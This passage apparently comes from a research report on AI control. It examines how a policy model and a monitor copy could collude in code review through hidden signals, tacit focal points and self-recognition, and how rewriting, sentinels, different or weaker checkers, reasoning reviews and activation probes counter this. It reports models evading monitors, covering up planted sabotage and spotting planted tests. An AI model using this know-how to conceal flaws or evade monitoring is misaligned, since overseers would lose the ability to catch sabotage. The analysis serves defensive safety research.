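Anwar and colleagues tested the first two requirements with six hidden signals in summaries of loan applications. A fine-tuned model learned to convey a single fact about each applicant that the correct decision depended on. It read the signal perfectly before any rewriting. The researchers then tried two sets of rewriting instructions, one mild and one aggressive.

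The mild rewriter fully removed only one of the six signals. The aggressive one greatly weakened four but left two nearly intact, and it damaged the content of 12–24% of the summaries, depending on the signal. In one case, it relabelled annual expenses as monthly without changing the figure, a twelvefold error. On summaries with no hidden signal, the aggressive rewriting made decisions more lenient. Another model's accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%.

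The two signals that survived were in the summary's meaning, not its wording, so a perfectly faithful rewriter would preserve them. Something similar could happen in code review. If the choice of flaw is the signal, a rewriter cannot remove the signal without changing the flaw that the monitor is supposed to find.

This result is compatible with the 2023 one, although the two appear to conflict. Each of the six signals conveyed one bit per summary, so even a signal that survived perfectly would be within Roger and Greenblatt's limit of 2 bits per answer. The later experiment also favoured the sender, because the researchers had planted clear signals through fine-tuning. A code that emerged during ordinary training might be messier and easier to disrupt.

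Anthropic has tested for hidden reasoning by rewriting a model's reasoning and training two copies of an earlier version of the model, one on the original text and one on the rewritten text. It then compared their performance. Anwar and colleagues argue that neither outcome is conclusive. If the copies perform equally well, there may have been no hidden content, or it may have survived the rewriting. If the copy trained on the rewritten text performs worse, the rewriter may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning.

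### Weak and strong rewriters

A rewriter too weak to read hidden messages may damage text it does not understand. Roger and Greenblatt add that it may understand the text and still be unable to produce an alternative. For example, it may flag a large prime number in a cryptographic program as a possible hidden message, but be unable to find another prime to replace it.

A stronger rewriter would do less damage to the text, but it might keep the mark deliberately. If the rewriter is another copy of the policy, it may know the code, and the developer would then have a third model to distrust. Even an honest strong rewriter could pass on a mark by accident, because a rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps any signal in it.

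A developer can soften this dilemma by giving the rewritten version only to the monitor and shipping the original. The damage from rewriting then affects the review instead of the product. However, the monitor would be checking a slightly different version from the one shipped. A weak rewriter might accidentally remove a real flaw from the monitor's version, and an honest monitor would then approve the flawed original.

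Roger and Greenblatt suggest making the text easier to rewrite. A developer could enforce strict coding standards that leave fewer arbitrary choices, or penalise a policy that picks an unusual example where a standard one would do. A weaker model could then be enough to rewrite the text. The policy would have less freedom to write good solutions in unusual ways, which is part of the safety tax.

Training the rewriter may also help. Anwar and colleagues trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite text from a model that used private code words in a simple task about coin flips. They rewarded the rewriter when an outside reader could use the text as well as the original model could, and penalised it when the original model's answer changed. The rewriter learned to turn the code into text outsiders could understand, and nearly eliminated the original model's advantage.

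This is encouraging because a small model was enough to do the rewriting, and it preserved the useful content. But the researchers knew which model used the code and could train against its honest answers. A developer facing real collusion would not know whether a code existed, and the monitor would have a reason not to help.

### Traits that pass through faithful paraphrases

Another experiment suggests that a rewriter's preferences can leave a trace in its text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained words linked to the animal, and trained another instance of the same model on 10,000 of those that remained.

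A model trained on paraphrases from a dolphin-loving model named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. The difference for eagles was 11 points. Both differences hardly changed when the original sentences insulted the animal (18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles). A second AI judge found few errors in the paraphrases, so the differences probably came from wording choices that preserved the meaning.

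The experiment shows that a biased rewriter can add a trace of itself to innocent text, even when it paraphrases faithfully. This is not direct evidence against the rewriting defence, because the model with the preference wrote the paraphrases itself. A test of the defence would have a neutral rewriter paraphrase a biased policy's text, then check whether the policy's trace survived.

The effect also arises in training. The second model went through 10,000 paraphrases ten times, and each pass adjusted its weights. A monitor reviewing a patch does not change its weights and must get the signal from a single text. A trace too faint to notice in any one sentence can shift a model's preferences over many thousands of examples and still be useless as a mark.

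Gisler and colleagues also used only one model, as both teacher and student, and found a strong effect for only two of the five animals. The increases for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the increase for owls could have been due to chance.

The result is more relevant to how developers choose and train their models. A developer who trains a monitor on text written by the policy might pass on the policy's traits, even after careful filtering. A rewriter from the policy's own family could also add traces that another model in that family is unusually likely to pick up, although nobody has shown this happening when a model reads text without being trained on it.

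### Measuring hidden content by its usefulness

If text with a hidden message can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text, a developer may do better to look at what readers can do with it. Anwar and colleagues propose comparing a receiver, the model that may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. If the text helps the receiver with some task much more than it helps the sentinel, it probably contains something only the receiver can decode.

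To measure this, the developer first scores each reader on the task without the text, then with it. The improvement is the amount of information that the reader could use:

I = score with the text − score without it

The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. The normalised gap is this difference divided by the receiver's improvement, so 0 means both readers benefit equally and 1 means only the receiver benefits.

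In the coin-flip task, for example, access to the text improved the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. It improved the accuracy of a sentinel that knew some of the code words by 37 points, leaving a gap of 15 points, or 0.29 after normalisation. When the sentinel had learned none of the code words, the normalised gap rose to 0.92.

The measure works without a sample of innocent text and can detect a message that is perfectly hidden in Cachin's sense. It also depends on what a message can do rather than on its length, so a single bit can produce a large gap if it determines a decision. In the loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues found gaps of 27 to 52 points for all six signals, including the two that had survived both rewriters.

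But the developer has to choose the right task and know the correct answers. A suitable task for detecting the message "cover for this one" would be telling the policy's deliberate flaws from its accidental ones. The developer could create labelled examples by instructing the policy to sabotage some of its work, but the policy might not then use the code it would use when sabotaging on its own initiative.

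The measure also relies on the receiver doing its best, so a colluding monitor could reduce the measured gap by deliberately doing badly on the task. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is difficult if the developer keeps the sentinel's identity secret, because the monitor must do about as badly as a model it knows nothing about. Secrecy helps against a monitor that performs suspiciously worse than the sentinel, but a monitor may not need to match the sentinel exactly. The measure also misses a message that the monitor will act on only after the test.

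### Does the measure need an equally able reader?

The sentinel should be about as capable as the receiver. If it is weaker, it may fail to use information that any more capable model could use, and the developer may mistake the difference in ability for a hidden message. A weaker sentinel can also make the gap too small. When Anwar and colleagues used a sentinel with 3 billion parameters and a receiver with 14 billion, the gap was negative for lightly encoded text, because the weaker model did worse on its own and so had more to gain from reading another model's reasoning.

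Sentinels can make up some of the difference in ability by reasoning for longer. When the researchers had them do this with the coin-flip texts, the sentinels worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank. A developer can also try several sentinels of increasing ability, because a gap that persists with the strongest ones is better evidence of a code than a gap that appears only with a weak one.

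However, the sentinel must also be unable to read the code. Another copy of the model would match a copy monitor's ability, but it could probably decode whatever the monitor could, so the gap would be close to zero however much was hidden in the text. Using a related model may also shrink the gap. In an experiment where the receiver was a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, gaps were smaller with sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than with sentinels based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because models from the same family can partly decode each other's text.

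The best sentinel would therefore be an equally capable model from a different developer. Such a model may not exist when the policy is the most capable model available, and the policy's developer may be reluctant to show the code under review to a competitor's model.

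## Replacing the copy with a different or weaker model

A copy of the policy may be able to work out what to cover up just by reasoning as the policy did, so measures against hidden messages are not enough. Replacing the copy with a different or weaker model should make this harder, but the replacement may miss flaws that an honest copy would have caught.

### Agreeing without a message

Suppose two people who cannot communicate each choose a number from 1 to 100, and win a prize if they choose the same one. Random choices would match 1% of the time. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) explains that people do much better because they often choose numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points.

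If 40% of people choose 1, 30% choose 50, 20% choose 100 and the rest scatter, two of them will match with probability

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² ≈ 0.29,

or 29%. The same sum applies to two copies of a model that choose independently. Copies therefore don't match automatically. If a model chooses one option 60% of the time and another 40%, two copies match only 52% of the time. A different model that always chose the first option would match it 60% of the time. Copies have an advantage mainly when the model is decisive.

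To collude, the policy and the monitor must choose the same flaws to cover up. "Cover up anything that would let an outsider take over an account" might be a focal point for two models with the same hidden aim. They would have more trouble coordinating on a flaw that looks like dozens of accidental ones.

### Focal points for language models

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on questions that researchers had earlier asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each player chose from a short list of options and tried to match an unseen partner. The score is 1 when players choose at random and rises as they match more often. On the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, Llama models 2.50 and Qwen models 2.14.

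When the researchers pooled seven models from three families, people clearly outperformed them in Nottingham. The models coordinated substantially better when they all came from one family. Each family contained related versions of a model rather than exact copies, so these results do not show how well two copies would coordinate.

When trying to match each other's choices, models often settle on different options from people. In one question, the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Two people matched about 87% of the time, mostly by choosing money. The models favoured chocolate and matched about 54% of the time. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

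More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, often wrote long justifications and then chose whichever option came first in a shuffled list. A larger model did better in a bargaining game in which each player had to guess how a human partner would divide a set of discs. The partners earned 32.0 points on average with GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 with the smaller GPT-oss-20B.

### Do copies coordinate better than different models?

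Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, made this comparison in several games. In one of them, Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can switch on a light that Bob can see, without penalty, or remove the wall for a 5-point penalty. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The light would work perfectly if both players took it to mean "cat", but it could just as easily mean "dog". Removing the wall guarantees them a net 5 points.

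Five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote programs to play these games. The researchers then paired separately written programs, with some pairs coming from the same model and others from different models.

| Game | Score from playing safe | Average score, same model | Average score, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog, one round | 5 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Similar game, ten rounds | 50 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
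| Ten rounds with scrambled signals | 50 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Card game whose labels suggest an order | 8 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

In the one-round cat and dog game, pairs from the same model failed 37% of the time. Pairs from different models failed 51% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro never failed when paired with their own programs, but failed about 60% of the time with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 83% of the time with its own programs. Each model had only three same-model pairs, so these figures are rough.

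For models like GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, replacing a copy with a different model could make tacit coordination much harder. But it would make no difference in a situation like the card game, where the labels suggested an order, such as matching the first action to the first card. Nearly all the programs used that order, whichever model wrote them.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 coordinated worse when it knew its partner was a copy, although that knowledge should help. When it played Alice directly, without writing a program, it removed the wall about 75% of the time. After the researchers told it that Bob was an identical instance, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it behaved as though the two copies shared a convention for using the light, but it switched the light on whichever animal it saw, so the light told Bob nothing.

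The results give little support to the premise that tacit coordination improves with general capability. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6–11% of cases, and a very large Qwen model played worse than one with 14 billion parameters. However, removing the wall is the best choice only for partners with no shared convention. Two copies that reliably gave the light the same meaning would do better by using the light, so a model that rarely removes the wall may still coordinate well with its copies.

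Feedback seems to matter more than capability. When copies of Grok 4.1 Fast played directly, they failed in 53% of one-round games. In the ten-round version, they averaged 95.8 points out of 100, because they could settle on a convention early and reuse it. A policy that sees which of its flaws the monitor reports gets similar feedback. A coding agent usually needs review comments to do its work, but a developer can start the agent on each task with no memory of earlier reviews.

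### What a third copy can reveal

A convention that is obvious to two copies should be obvious to a third, and the developer can run as many copies as it likes. Hayler and colleagues worked out each model's habits by putting it in the same position 100 times. A developer could give 100 copies the same flawed code to review and see which flaws they tend to approve.

Human investigators should not rely on their own guesses about what stands out, since few would have thought of the prime number. Asking a copy directly may not work either, because a model willing to collude has a reason to mislead them. Putting the copy in the monitor's position and watching what it does is safer, but this works only if the copy believes the situation is real, which is also the weakness of planted test cases.

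Even so, a partial answer would be useful. If a developer learned that a monitor covers up only flaws in account recovery, they could add flaws of that kind to an audit that would otherwise never catch the monitor.

### Can models recognise their own writing?

A monitor that is not told who wrote the code might look for signs that the author was a copy of itself. This requires self-recognition, the ability to tell its own text from that of others. The evidence that models have this ability is mixed.

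In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) tested self-recognition with a method based on security questions. They had ten models write questions whose answers should help a model identify itself, collected answers from all ten, and asked each model to pick out its own. They found no general or consistent self-recognition. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 also usually chose Opus's answer, picking its own only 30% of the time. Across the experiment, models tended to pick the answer they rated best.

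Some models did identify their own answers over 90% of the time on a few questions. These answers often had a distinctive opening or format. No question worked well for more than five models, but a model could perhaps combine several good questions to identify itself reliably.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues gave ten newer models texts of about 100 or 500 words and asked which of the ten had written each one (*Know Thyself?*, October 2025). The models were right 10–11% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. On the longer texts, only four models ever named themselves as the author, and GPT-4.1 did so every time. Almost 98% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts.

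Some of these failures may occur because models avoid claiming authorship unless they are certain. In one explanation, this was why GPT-5 leaned towards denying that it had written a text. A monitor with the same habit could detect signs that a text was its own and still deny writing it.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, found that models' internal activity differed between their own texts and others' even when their answers did not show that they could tell them apart. The researchers gave three models with 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models were right 39–49% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then used the difference in internal activity to classify each text, and edited that activity so that the model gave the corresponding answer. Average accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%.

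A separate procedure identified the author, and the edit made the model report the result. The improvement therefore did not come from training the models, and it does not show that they can use this information themselves. It does suggest that a model might only need to learn how to use information it already has, which would be easier than learning the ability from scratch.

### What a monitor would need beyond self-recognition

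A colluding monitor may not need to recognise the policy's style to know that the policy wrote the code. The developer's instructions may name the model that wrote it, or the monitor may know that companies often use copies of a model to review its work. But the monitor cannot tell which flaws the policy left on purpose just from knowing the author, because the policy may have written 200 flaws by accident and one deliberately, all in the same style.

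Self-recognition could, however, help a monitor spot planted tests. If humans write the planted flaws and the policy writes the real ones, the monitor can cover up only the flaws that look like its own work. Zhou and colleagues' procedure distinguished a Qwen model's text from human text 99.5% of the time, but from a Llama model's text only 66% of the time. If a monitor could distinguish planted flaws from real ones just as accurately, and mistook planted for real as often as real for planted, a developer would need 598 human-written flaws for a 95% chance of catching it, but only 8 written by the Llama model.

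An unaided monitor would probably do much worse, since the same Qwen model was right only 46% of the time on human text before the edit. Still, a developer can remove the clue by having a copy of the policy write the planted flaws. The copy might deliberately leave a sign in them, so using flaws from several authors is safer than relying on the copy alone.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

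A different model is useful as a monitor only if it catches flaws that the policy and its copies miss. Researchers usually use multiple-choice questions to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each and are both wrong on 15 of them. If each chose at random among the three wrong answers, they would agree on about five of the 15. If they agree on nine, their agreement rate when both are wrong is 60%, well above the 33% expected by chance.

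*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) used this measure and found that models' errors are correlated. The correlation was substantially higher for models with the same developer or base architecture, which supports choosing a monitor that shares neither with the policy. But it was also substantially higher for more accurate models, so a developer who wants a monitor as capable as the policy is choosing from the models whose mistakes are most likely to resemble the policy's.

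*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that also counts agreement on correct answers and uses the probability a model gives to each option. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions with ten options each, and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. But on one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

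Some of the similarity among strong models may come from the test questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being correct and may attract more accurate models. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so the ones it misses may have an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Two strong models could agree on such questions without having similar weaknesses elsewhere.

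The measure is also hard to apply to monitors. A monitor usually classifies code as either acceptable or unacceptable, so when two monitors are both wrong, their agreement rate is 100% even if their mistakes are independent. A developer needs to know how often the second monitor misses a flaw that the first has missed. Kim and colleagues found similar results when they measured agreement on questions that at least one model got wrong, which is closer to what the developer needs, but their questions still had more than two possible answers.

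### What a second model is still worth

Unlike collusion, similar mistakes show up in planted tests, so the developer can measure the problem and perhaps correct it with better instructions or training. They still reduce what the developer gains from a second model. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same flaw 4% of the time. If the second misses 60% of the flaws that the first has missed, the figure is 12%, which is three times as high but still better than the 20% missed by one monitor alone. A capable policy could also exploit weaknesses the monitors share, without any help from them.

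Similar mistakes can make a majority vote of models less accurate. In the test of legal questions reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

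Monitoring can make better use of such minority answers than a vote can, because a monitor that reports a flaw can identify where it is. A developer can investigate every report, even if 14 of 15 monitors approve the code. Investigating every report means more false alarms, however. If each of the 15 monitors independently flags 5% of sound changes by mistake, about 54% of sound changes will be flagged by at least one monitor.

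Using different models also helps little if they all rely on the same information. In the payment experiments described earlier, Zanolini tested a rule that approved a payment only if the monitors in favour had used at least two separate sources of evidence. It wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. For code, one monitor might read the change, another run it against test accounts and a third compare it with the original request. Whoever plans the checks has to make sure that the policy did not write all the evidence.

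A different model may still be willing to collude. Its developer may have trained it on similar data with similar methods, and some models have protected unrelated models without being asked. A developer should therefore test the new monitor for collusion too.

### How much worse is a weaker checker?

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how far a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They treated oversight as a game and gave both players scores on the Elo scale, which chess players use. In the usual form of the scale, the weaker player wins with probability

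1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the difference between the players' scores. The table shows what this formula gives. In its last column, the rules favour the checker by 200 points, for example because it can run the code as often as it likes.

| Gap in general skill at the game | Checker's chance in an even game | Checker's chance with a 200-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 76% |
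| 200 | 24% | 50% |
| 400 | 9% | 24% |
| 600 | 3% | 9% |
| 800 | 1% | 3% |

The same gap in general capability can produce different gaps in skill at the game. Engels and colleagues modelled skill as rising in a straight line with general capability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a model is too weak to play, and on the upper one, it plays so well that more general capability makes no difference. They fitted this relationship to four games: Mafia, Debate, Wargames and Backdoor Code. Backdoor Code is the closest to the password-flaw example.

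The slope of the line matters as much as the gap. If two points of general capability add only one point of skill, a capability gap of 400 becomes a skill gap of 200 in the game, and the checker's chance of winning an even game is 24% instead of 9%. The upper plateau also helps the checker, because if the policy has already reached it, further progress doesn't make the policy any harder to check. This may be true of simple tasks, such as noticing that a program sends passwords to an unknown address, but it is less likely for finding subtle flaws in an encryption routine.

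The argument that defences weaken applies fully while the policy's skill at the game is still rising. If the checker stays the same and each new generation of the policy gains 100 points of skill, the checker's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36% after one generation, 24% after two and 9% after four.

### Checking in several steps

A developer could instead close the gap in steps. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and derive the number of steps that gives the best chance of success.

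For example, suppose the policy is 400 points ahead of the weakest model, and the rules give the checker a 400-point advantage at every step. A single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Without the checker's advantage, even two steps would be worse than one, because each would succeed only 24% of the time.

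These calculations assume the checker is honest. But small steps in ability also make the checker more similar to the model it oversees, which was the original problem with using copies. If an untrustworthy model passes its check, it becomes the checker for the next model, and the two might collude. A developer who chooses the steps only to limit the gap in ability may therefore create more opportunities for collusion.

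### A capable monitor or an honest one?

A developer might think a copy is probably honest and so prefer it to a weaker checker. Suppose there is a 95% chance that training left the model with no unwanted aim, and that an honest copy would catch 90% of planted flaws. A weaker checker that catches only 24% seems a poor substitute.

This reasoning gives too much weight to cases where the model has no unwanted aim, since the policy is unlikely to plant a flaw in those cases. The developer should instead estimate how likely the copy is to be honest if the policy is committing sabotage. Because the two share their weights, that probability may be only 10%. The copy would then catch 10% × 90% = 9% of sabotage, well below the weaker checker's 24%.

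A different model might do better than either. If there is a 70% chance that it is honest when the policy is not, and it catches 80% of flaws when honest, it would catch 56% of sabotage. All of these figures are invented, but the comparison does not depend on their being exact. A copy can be excellent at finding honest mistakes and still be the wrong choice for catching sabotage, so a developer could use a copy to look for mistakes and another model to look for sabotage.

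### Is collusion easier to spot than the flaw?

A checker can raise an alarm without proving that a monitor colluded. Proof would require showing both that the work contained a flaw and that the monitor knew about it, which seems harder than finding the flaw alone. But a checker may be able to tell that something is wrong with a review without understanding the code. For example, the monitor that wrote "This is sabotage" revealed that it knew, even to readers who could never have found the sabotage themselves.

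A weaker checker can also compare reviews, since it only has to notice when one reviewer approves a change and the other flags it. Suppose a copy and a different model review the same 1,000 changes and, when both are honest, disagree about 50. If the copy covers up one planted flaw and the different model reports it, there are 51 disagreements. A human expert can examine those 51 changes instead of all 1,000.

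Confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding it. A weaker checker may be unlikely to find one bad line of code among 5,000, but if another monitor points to the line and explains how to use it to take over a test account, the checker can try the attack. Weaker checkers are therefore much more useful alongside a capable, honest monitor than on their own. They don't gain this advantage if every capable monitor colludes or has the same blind spot, because then no monitor points them to the line.

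Relying on a monitor's explanation is riskier than testing a demonstration. A strong monitor may be able to give a convincing reason why a flawed line is safe, and a weak checker may be easily persuaded. In experiments by Davidson and colleagues, weaker models consistently preferred stronger models' answers to their own, including when they were asked which answer was better rather than which was theirs. Those were ordinary answers, not attempts to deceive. A developer can reduce the risk by having the checker accept only evidence it can test, such as a program that fails before a repair and works after it. This is easier when a monitor reports a flaw than when it approves the code, because no single test can show that a program has no flaws.

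## Reading a monitor's reasoning and internal activity

If a colluding monitor leaves some trace of what it detected, a weak checker can catch it without understanding the code. The trace might be in the monitor's chain of thought or in its internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. A developer can look for either during ordinary reviews, so this defence could catch a monitor that recognises every planted test.

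Reading a monitor's reasoning matters more than reading a policy's, because a monitor's actions reveal little. OpenAI expects that highly destructive actions by a policy would usually look incriminating even to a reader who saw only the actions. Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot because it can look like an honest mistake. When a monitor covers up a flaw, its only action is an approval, which can also look like an honest mistake.

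### When a model has to reason in writing

A language model produces text one token at a time and passes each token through the same fixed series of layers. If a problem takes more successive steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. For example, a monitor reviewing a long login procedure may have to track how each step changes a user's permissions before it can tell that the last step grants too many.

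The best reason to trust a model's written reasoning is that the model needs it to reach the answer. A model that left out steps it needed, or replaced them with false ones, would usually get the wrong answer. If the model could have answered without writing anything, the text might be accurate, incomplete or made up for the reader, and a correct answer does not show which.

Models need to write out less of their reasoning than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI published with its own, gave models competition maths problems and did not let them reason in writing. It measured difficulty in minutes and looked for the level at which each model solves half the problems. That level was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The institute warns that the Astra figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training. The figures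 also do not show how large a code change Astra could review without writing anything, because reviewing code is a different task.

### Control over written reasoning

A model may also be able to shape the reasoning it does write. OpenAI measures this with more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Long reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compares models at similar lengths. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions that OpenAI reports and for all eight kinds of instruction. The UK institute also found an increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, although control still weakened as the reasoning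 got longer.

A model that follows a style rule, such as writing only in lowercase, still shows how it reached its answer. One of OpenAI's examples comes closer to hiding a thought. When the company asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The two earlier models wrote about the question anyway. But Astra probably didn't need written reasoning to answer the trivia question, and it could not hide its work on maths problems that required long reasoning.

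OpenAI is still investigating why control increased. Control grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning. The company is also confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase. As control increased, Astra also became better at working without written reasoning. This fits the premise that such abilities rise with general capability, but three models from one developer are not enough to establish a trend.

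### The decline in monitorability

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a second model can tell what a first model did. In its tests, the second model reads the first model's reasoning and judges, for example, whether a hint influenced the first model's answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because of its brevity. Astra often left out evidence that the second model needed, and it was more likely than Sol to write nothing or almost nothing.

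In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length. In two others it remained, because Astra gave a reason that seemed independent of what had influenced its answer. Such a reason would be more worrying in a monitor than brevity, because a developer can see that a chain of thought is empty, whereas a plausible reason for approving a flawed change looks like an ordinary mistake.

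A reader that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning also generally did worse than it had with Sol. The UK institute could usually understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed, with more unclear phrases. In the institute's long cybersecurity tests, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that Astra should have supplied to outside users were missing. A company that rents its monitor from a developer may therefore be unable to use this defence, even if the developer can.

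When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, Astra evaded monitoring more successfully than Sol did. The same was sometimes true without that instruction, when Astra knew that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade its monitors. Overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The evasion results therefore mainly show Astra's ability to evade monitors, not its tendency to do so. But the brevity also appeared in tests without such instructions.

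OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that examine more than the chain of thought. If later models decline as much as Astra did, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its current monitoring would detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### How much reasoning a cover-up needs

To cover up a flaw, a monitor has to find it, decide to conceal it and write an approval. Finding the flaw may take a lot of reasoning, but concealing it takes very little, because the monitor only has to give the opposite verdict. A developer reading the chain of thought is therefore more likely to see the monitor work out the flaw than plan a cover-up. The sign of a cover-up is reasoning that identifies a flaw, followed by an approval, and Rivera and colleagues count this pattern in their strict count.

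How much a developer can learn from a monitor's written reasoning depends on how hard the flaw is to find. Suppose an honest monitor finds 80 of 100 planted flaws when it reasons in writing, and 50 when the developer switches the reasoning off. If those 50 are all among the 80, the monitor needs written reasoning for only the other 30. A colluding monitor of equal skill could recognise the 50 and leave no trace in its reasoning. If the next model still finds 80 with written reasoning but now finds 70 without it, only 10 depend on writing, and the developer has lost two-thirds of the cases in which the reasoning had to reveal something.

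A colluding monitor may not need to find the flaw. If the policy has marked the change, or the monitor can guess that it should not look closely, the monitor can write a superficial review and approve the code. The developer could look for reviews that are unusually short for the difficulty of the code, but this works less well with a model that often writes briefly.

The monitor may need more reasoning to decide whether anyone will check its verdict. Weighing many small signs of a test can take several steps, and OpenAI's o3 wrote about its graders in some tests. A search for such passages might catch a cautious colluder that never mentions the flaw, but it would miss one that always covers up the same kind of flaw, because that monitor doesn't need to decide whether it will be checked.

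A developer can also make the monitor write more than it needs to, for example by requiring it to explain what each changed function does before it gives a verdict. The monitor could still lie, but it would have to make a false claim about specific code, such as saying that the password-reset page verifies the user's identity. A weaker checker may be able to test that claim even if it could not have found the flaw on its own.

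### How to build a probe for collusion

If a monitor recognises a flaw without writing anything down, the evidence may still be in its internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes to find collusion among AI agents.

The researchers first collected examples from 50 scenarios. In each, a committee of four agents chose between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In the honest version, all four agents judged the case on its merits. In the collusive version, the researchers secretly told two agents to push for the worse option and let them plan in private before the discussion. They kept only the 36 collusive runs in which both agents voted as planned and their messages showed that they had coordinated.

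Next, they recorded each agent's activity at the end of its public messages, in several of the model's middle layers. The activity in one layer is a list of thousands of numbers. A linear classifier gives each number a weight, chosen so that colluding agents tend to get a high total and honest ones a low total. An agent's score is

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where the z's are the agent's activity, rescaled so that the numbers are comparable, and the w's are the weights. To take a tiny example with only two numbers and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activity 1.5 and 1.0 scores 1.7, while one with −0.5 and 0.25 scores −0.1.

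The researchers then tried five ways of turning the four agents' activity into one group score. The simplest takes the highest individual score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which works well if exactly two agents collude. A developer who suspects only the monitor could use the monitor's score alone.

Finally, they tested the probes on scenarios not used in training. For the familiar test, they trained on committees in 16 fields, such as medicine and finance, and tested on a 17th, repeating this for each field. For the unfamiliar tests, they used six other kinds of work and a card game in which one colluder passed information to another through ordinary table talk. One of the six was code review, in which an agent submits code with a planted flaw and a complicit reviewer comments only on cosmetic matters. This resembles the password-reset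 example, but with two honest reviewers also taking part.

The table gives the AUROC of the worst and best of the five methods for each model.

| Model | Familiar committees | Six other kinds of work | Code review alone | Card game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.67–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.39–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.76–1.00 |
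| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.57–0.80 | 0.40–0.99 |

GPT-OSS-20B's results for other kinds of work cover only three of the six, because in the rest it refused to collude or did not collude clearly enough to count.

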